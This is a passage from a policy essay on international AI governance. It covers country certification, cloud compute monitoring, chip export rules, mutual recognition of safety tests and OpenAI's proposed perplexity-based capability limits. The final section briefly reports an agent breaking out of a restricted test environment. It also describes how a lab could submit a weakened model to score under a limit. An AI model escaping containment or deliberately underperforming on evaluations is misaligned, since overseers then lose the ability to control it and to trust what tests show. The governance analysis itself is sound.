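2. It checks whether each country has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
3. Members bar imports of goods that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They can also refuse to sell those countries chips.
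4. To be certified, a country may itself have to pass these trade bans.

The last step addresses a common weakness of treaties, that each government would rather leave punishment to the others. Because the ban would already be in national law, a government would have to make an effort not to enforce it. But fewer countries might join as a result, and if a major market left, others could follow.

National regulators would inspect the developers, so foreign officials would not see the developers' trade secrets. A small country could ask the organization to inspect its developers instead. The proposal borrows from aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The share of countries complying with the task force's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, though Trager and colleagues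 note that the task force's effect on money laundering is hard to measure.

Certifying countries is equivalent to inspecting flag states in shipping. It puts direct pressure on the government that hosts a developer, whereas port inspection does so only indirectly. But a ship's flag does little to help inspectors predict its risk once they know who owns and manages it. A careful developer would lose its customers in member countries if its own country were uncertified, and a careless developer in a certified country would keep those customers until its own regulator noticed the problem.

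The import ban would also be hard to apply to anything but the model itself. A machine part that an engineer designed with an uncertified model looks like any other part, so customs officers would have to trust the supplier's word.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary from GovAI, the research center where some of the authors worked, suggested that a few major countries could start the scheme, but three years later they have not done so.

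### Cloud providers as gatekeepers

Many developers rent computing power, which gives regulators another place to check. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the companies that rent it out monitor their customers, much as banks watch for money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records, verify who their customers are and what they run, and cut off those who break the rules.

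A provider already knows how many chips a customer has and for how long, because it sends the bill. It can use this to estimate the size of a training run:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed used × seconds

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 34 percent of that speed, 40,000 of them would take about 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. (Heim and colleagues put the number of chips at around 60,000.) Colossus 2, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, could reach the threshold in a little over two days.

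A customer's bill does not show what the chips were doing. Software can guess from patterns in power use and network traffic, and in one study it correctly identified the type of AI model 95 percent of the time. Even that accuracy may be too low. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs, of which 10 were frontier training runs, and its software classified about 95 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag nine or ten of the frontier runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs.

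The provider also cannot see which data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Some chips have secure areas that could let a customer prove such facts without revealing anything else, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this in commercial use.

A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues argue that this is impractical for a model well above the threshold, since a run that needs ten times the threshold would have to be split among more than ten providers. Better algorithms are harder to guard against because they let a later model match an earlier one with less compute, possibly too little to reach the threshold.

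The largest gap is that many leading developers run their own data centers. A company that supplies its own computing power has little reason to report itself, so Heim and colleagues suggest direct inspections and whistleblower protections for such cases. They also warn that customers would move to other countries if only one government imposed these checks.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* would have required American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025.

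### Chips with conditions

Heim and colleagues also suggested a "club" of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with proper oversight of computing. The United States and its allies could do this because they controlled the manufacture of such chips.

The American "diffusion rule" of January 2025 partly did this. It set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with the easiest terms for close allies. Data center operators could qualify for larger supplies by meeting security standards. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some closed models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes an exception for a group of countries whose governments had taken measures against diversion.

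In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out that removing the rule would leave no American export control on renting out computing power. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that officials instead warned that foreign companies could be put on a trade blacklist for training models that might support Chinese weapons programs, even if the companies had broken no rule. The government sent a replacement for internal review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

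A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. It also narrows the gap that let ByteDance and others rent American chips in Southeast Asia. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide significant computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

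"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, with 36,000 chips rated at about 36,000 each, would be more than 100 times the threshold. Data centers that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a license or risk losing future supplies.

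The rule also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned buyers. The Commerce Secretary judged that these five countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

Part of the gatekeeping idea has become law, since data centers must now investigate who owns their customers. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions (BIS 2026). The rule shows that a government can attach conditions to chips, but it does not require safety inspections. A Malaysian data center must find out whether a customer is Chinese but does not have to check whether the customer tests its models.

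### Accepting another country's tests

In March 2026, United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* called on governments to recognize one another's core safety standards. To gain market access, developers would need "governance passports", which are auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored their models. An evaluator in one country could then test a model and other countries would accept the result, so developers would not have to repeat the test in each market. This would help small companies most, because they cannot afford dozens of compliance teams.

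Requiring every country to accept every other country's tests would also recreate the conditions for flags of convenience, because developers would look for the most lenient evaluator. Shipping deals with this by making acceptance provisional. A port inspector normally starts with the ship's existing certificates and looks further if there are clear grounds to doubt them. AI regulators would need a similar right to retest a model, and a record of which evaluators had passed models that later caused trouble.

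Governments would first have to agree on what to test. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance—Part 2*, see technical standards bodies as the most promising place for this. Each country's standards organization usually has one vote there, so small countries have more influence than they would by passing laws for foreign developers. The EU's AI Act gives such standards some force by presuming that developers who follow recognized ones comply with the Act. Mutual recognition of tests for frontier models is still a proposal.

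### One model, sold and unsold

Suppose a developer moves to a country with no AI law, trains a model there with 5 × 10²⁶ operations in its own data center, and offers it to businesses in the EU.

Under certification, nobody in Europe would need to examine the model. The international organization would refuse to certify the developer's new host country, and the EU, as a member, would have to keep the model out even if it were perfectly safe. Other members would do the same and might stop selling chips to that country. To regain access, the developer could move again, or the host country could pass a law and apply for certification.

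The AI Act's existing checks apply regardless of the host country's laws. The developer takes on the duties for models with systemic risk, but it does not need the Commission's approval to start selling. Safe models can therefore enter the market, but a dangerous one could be on sale for months before the Commission orders the developer to fix or withdraw it.

If a developer never sells a model and uses it only to write software and run research, the AI Act gives the Commission no basis to act, as long as nobody in the EU uses the output. The EU could make the company's other sales depend on safeguards for this model, but the Act does not do this.

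Certification would require the host country's regulator to license the training run, but this host is not certified, so members could only try to bar goods that the model had helped to make. Cloud gatekeeping would also miss the run, because the developer owns its chips. Chips are about the only thing that a foreign government can deny the developer of such a model. Export controls could have stopped this developer from buying them, and could still limit its next data center.

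### The right to refuse

Trager and colleagues believe that world trade law would allow the import bans they propose. The law permits restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. In a dispute, judges would weigh the importance of the ban's aim, how much the ban contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure was reasonably available.

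Certifying AI models by country of origin could conflict with trade rules. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges ruled against an American ban on shrimp from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles. The ban applied even to shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boats had fished in an uncertified country's waters. The United States made the scheme more flexible, and in 2001 the judges accepted it. A country that refused a well-tested AI model because of where it came from would similarly have to explain why it could not assess the model itself.

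A safer design would use certification as the Paris MoU uses flags, as one factor in deciding which products to inspect first.

Port states have a stronger legal basis for acting because a port is part of a country's own territory. The government can generally set conditions for entry, with exceptions for ships in distress and for treaty commitments. It can also use this power to change international rules. Shipping states accepted separate ballast tanks largely to head off an American proposal for more expensive double hulls. In 1990 the United States required double hulls anyway for tankers using its ports, and the IMO adopted a similar rule two years later.

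A port state has less power over what a ship did before it arrived. It can inspect the ship's tanks, but it generally needs a treaty to punish a discharge on the high seas. Market rules for AI have a similar limit. A government can easily justify testing what a model does today, but a rule about how the developer trained it abroad, such as the AI Act's copyright duty, is easier to challenge.

Retaliation may be a bigger obstacle than the law. If the EU barred a leading American model, Washington could restrict chips, cloud services or other models in return. Its order of June 2026 showed how quickly it can cut off foreign users. A certification scheme without the United States would also lose most of its control over chips. But Washington faces pressure too, since objections from its allies helped end the diffusion rule.

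Powerful governments can also take AI out of civilian rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that AI laws often exempt defense and national security, as the AI Act does, and that many rules in these areas are unpublished. Trager and colleagues also leave military AI out of their scheme. A government that wanted to shield an internal model could make it part of a defense program.

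### Finding the inspectors

A port inspector mostly looks for known faults, such as a fire door that does not close, while someone testing a frontier model has to look for abilities that perhaps nobody has noticed yet. The model's developer also understands it much better than the tester does.

Hacker and colleagues expect regulators to struggle to supervise AI developers, because regulators compete with developers for the same experts and may lose staff to them. Regulators' budgets also differed widely when the paper was written, with €46.5 million planned for the EU's AI Office and €116 million for Britain's AI Safety Institute. Hacker and colleagues are more optimistic about supervising the local businesses that use AI, which are smaller and easy to take to court.

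Most countries could not afford a full inspection team of their own and would need to share one, such as the service that Trager and colleagues proposed for small countries. A shared team would also apply the rules more evenly than separate national teams. But it would see the secrets of many developers, and governments of countries with leading AI companies might refuse to let it in.

### Limits agreed among developers

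On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where to set this limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

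Their suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. It measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

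A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better.

Anyone with suitable access to a model and some fresh text can calculate its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, much as a port inspector can sample a ship's ballast water. But a lab that wants to stay under a capability limit has a reason to score badly, and could submit a weakened version of its model. Training a model to solve problems can also make it more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. An inspector would therefore have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use, and run other tests alongside perplexity.

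The agreement would be hardest to apply to labs that did not join. OpenAI argues that shared rules are needed so that cautious labs do not fall behind. It says it hurt its competitive position in September by pausing work on its strongest models when an agent broke out of a restricted test environment. A lab outside the agreement could use such a pause to catch up, then win customers with a model above the limit.

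The labs cannot keep a rival's model out of Europe, so governments would have to refuse models above the limit unless the developer showed that it had the same safeguards as the members. Governments would also need records from cloud providers and chip sellers, and inspections of data centers that developers own, to find out about models that nobody sells. If an outside lab published its model's weights, a refusal would come too late to keep the model out.

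The members would also have to decide in advance what to do if an outsider exceeded the limit. Dropping the limit would let the least cautious lab set the pace for everyone, but keeping it would leave the most capable models to a lab that had never agreed to any safeguards.
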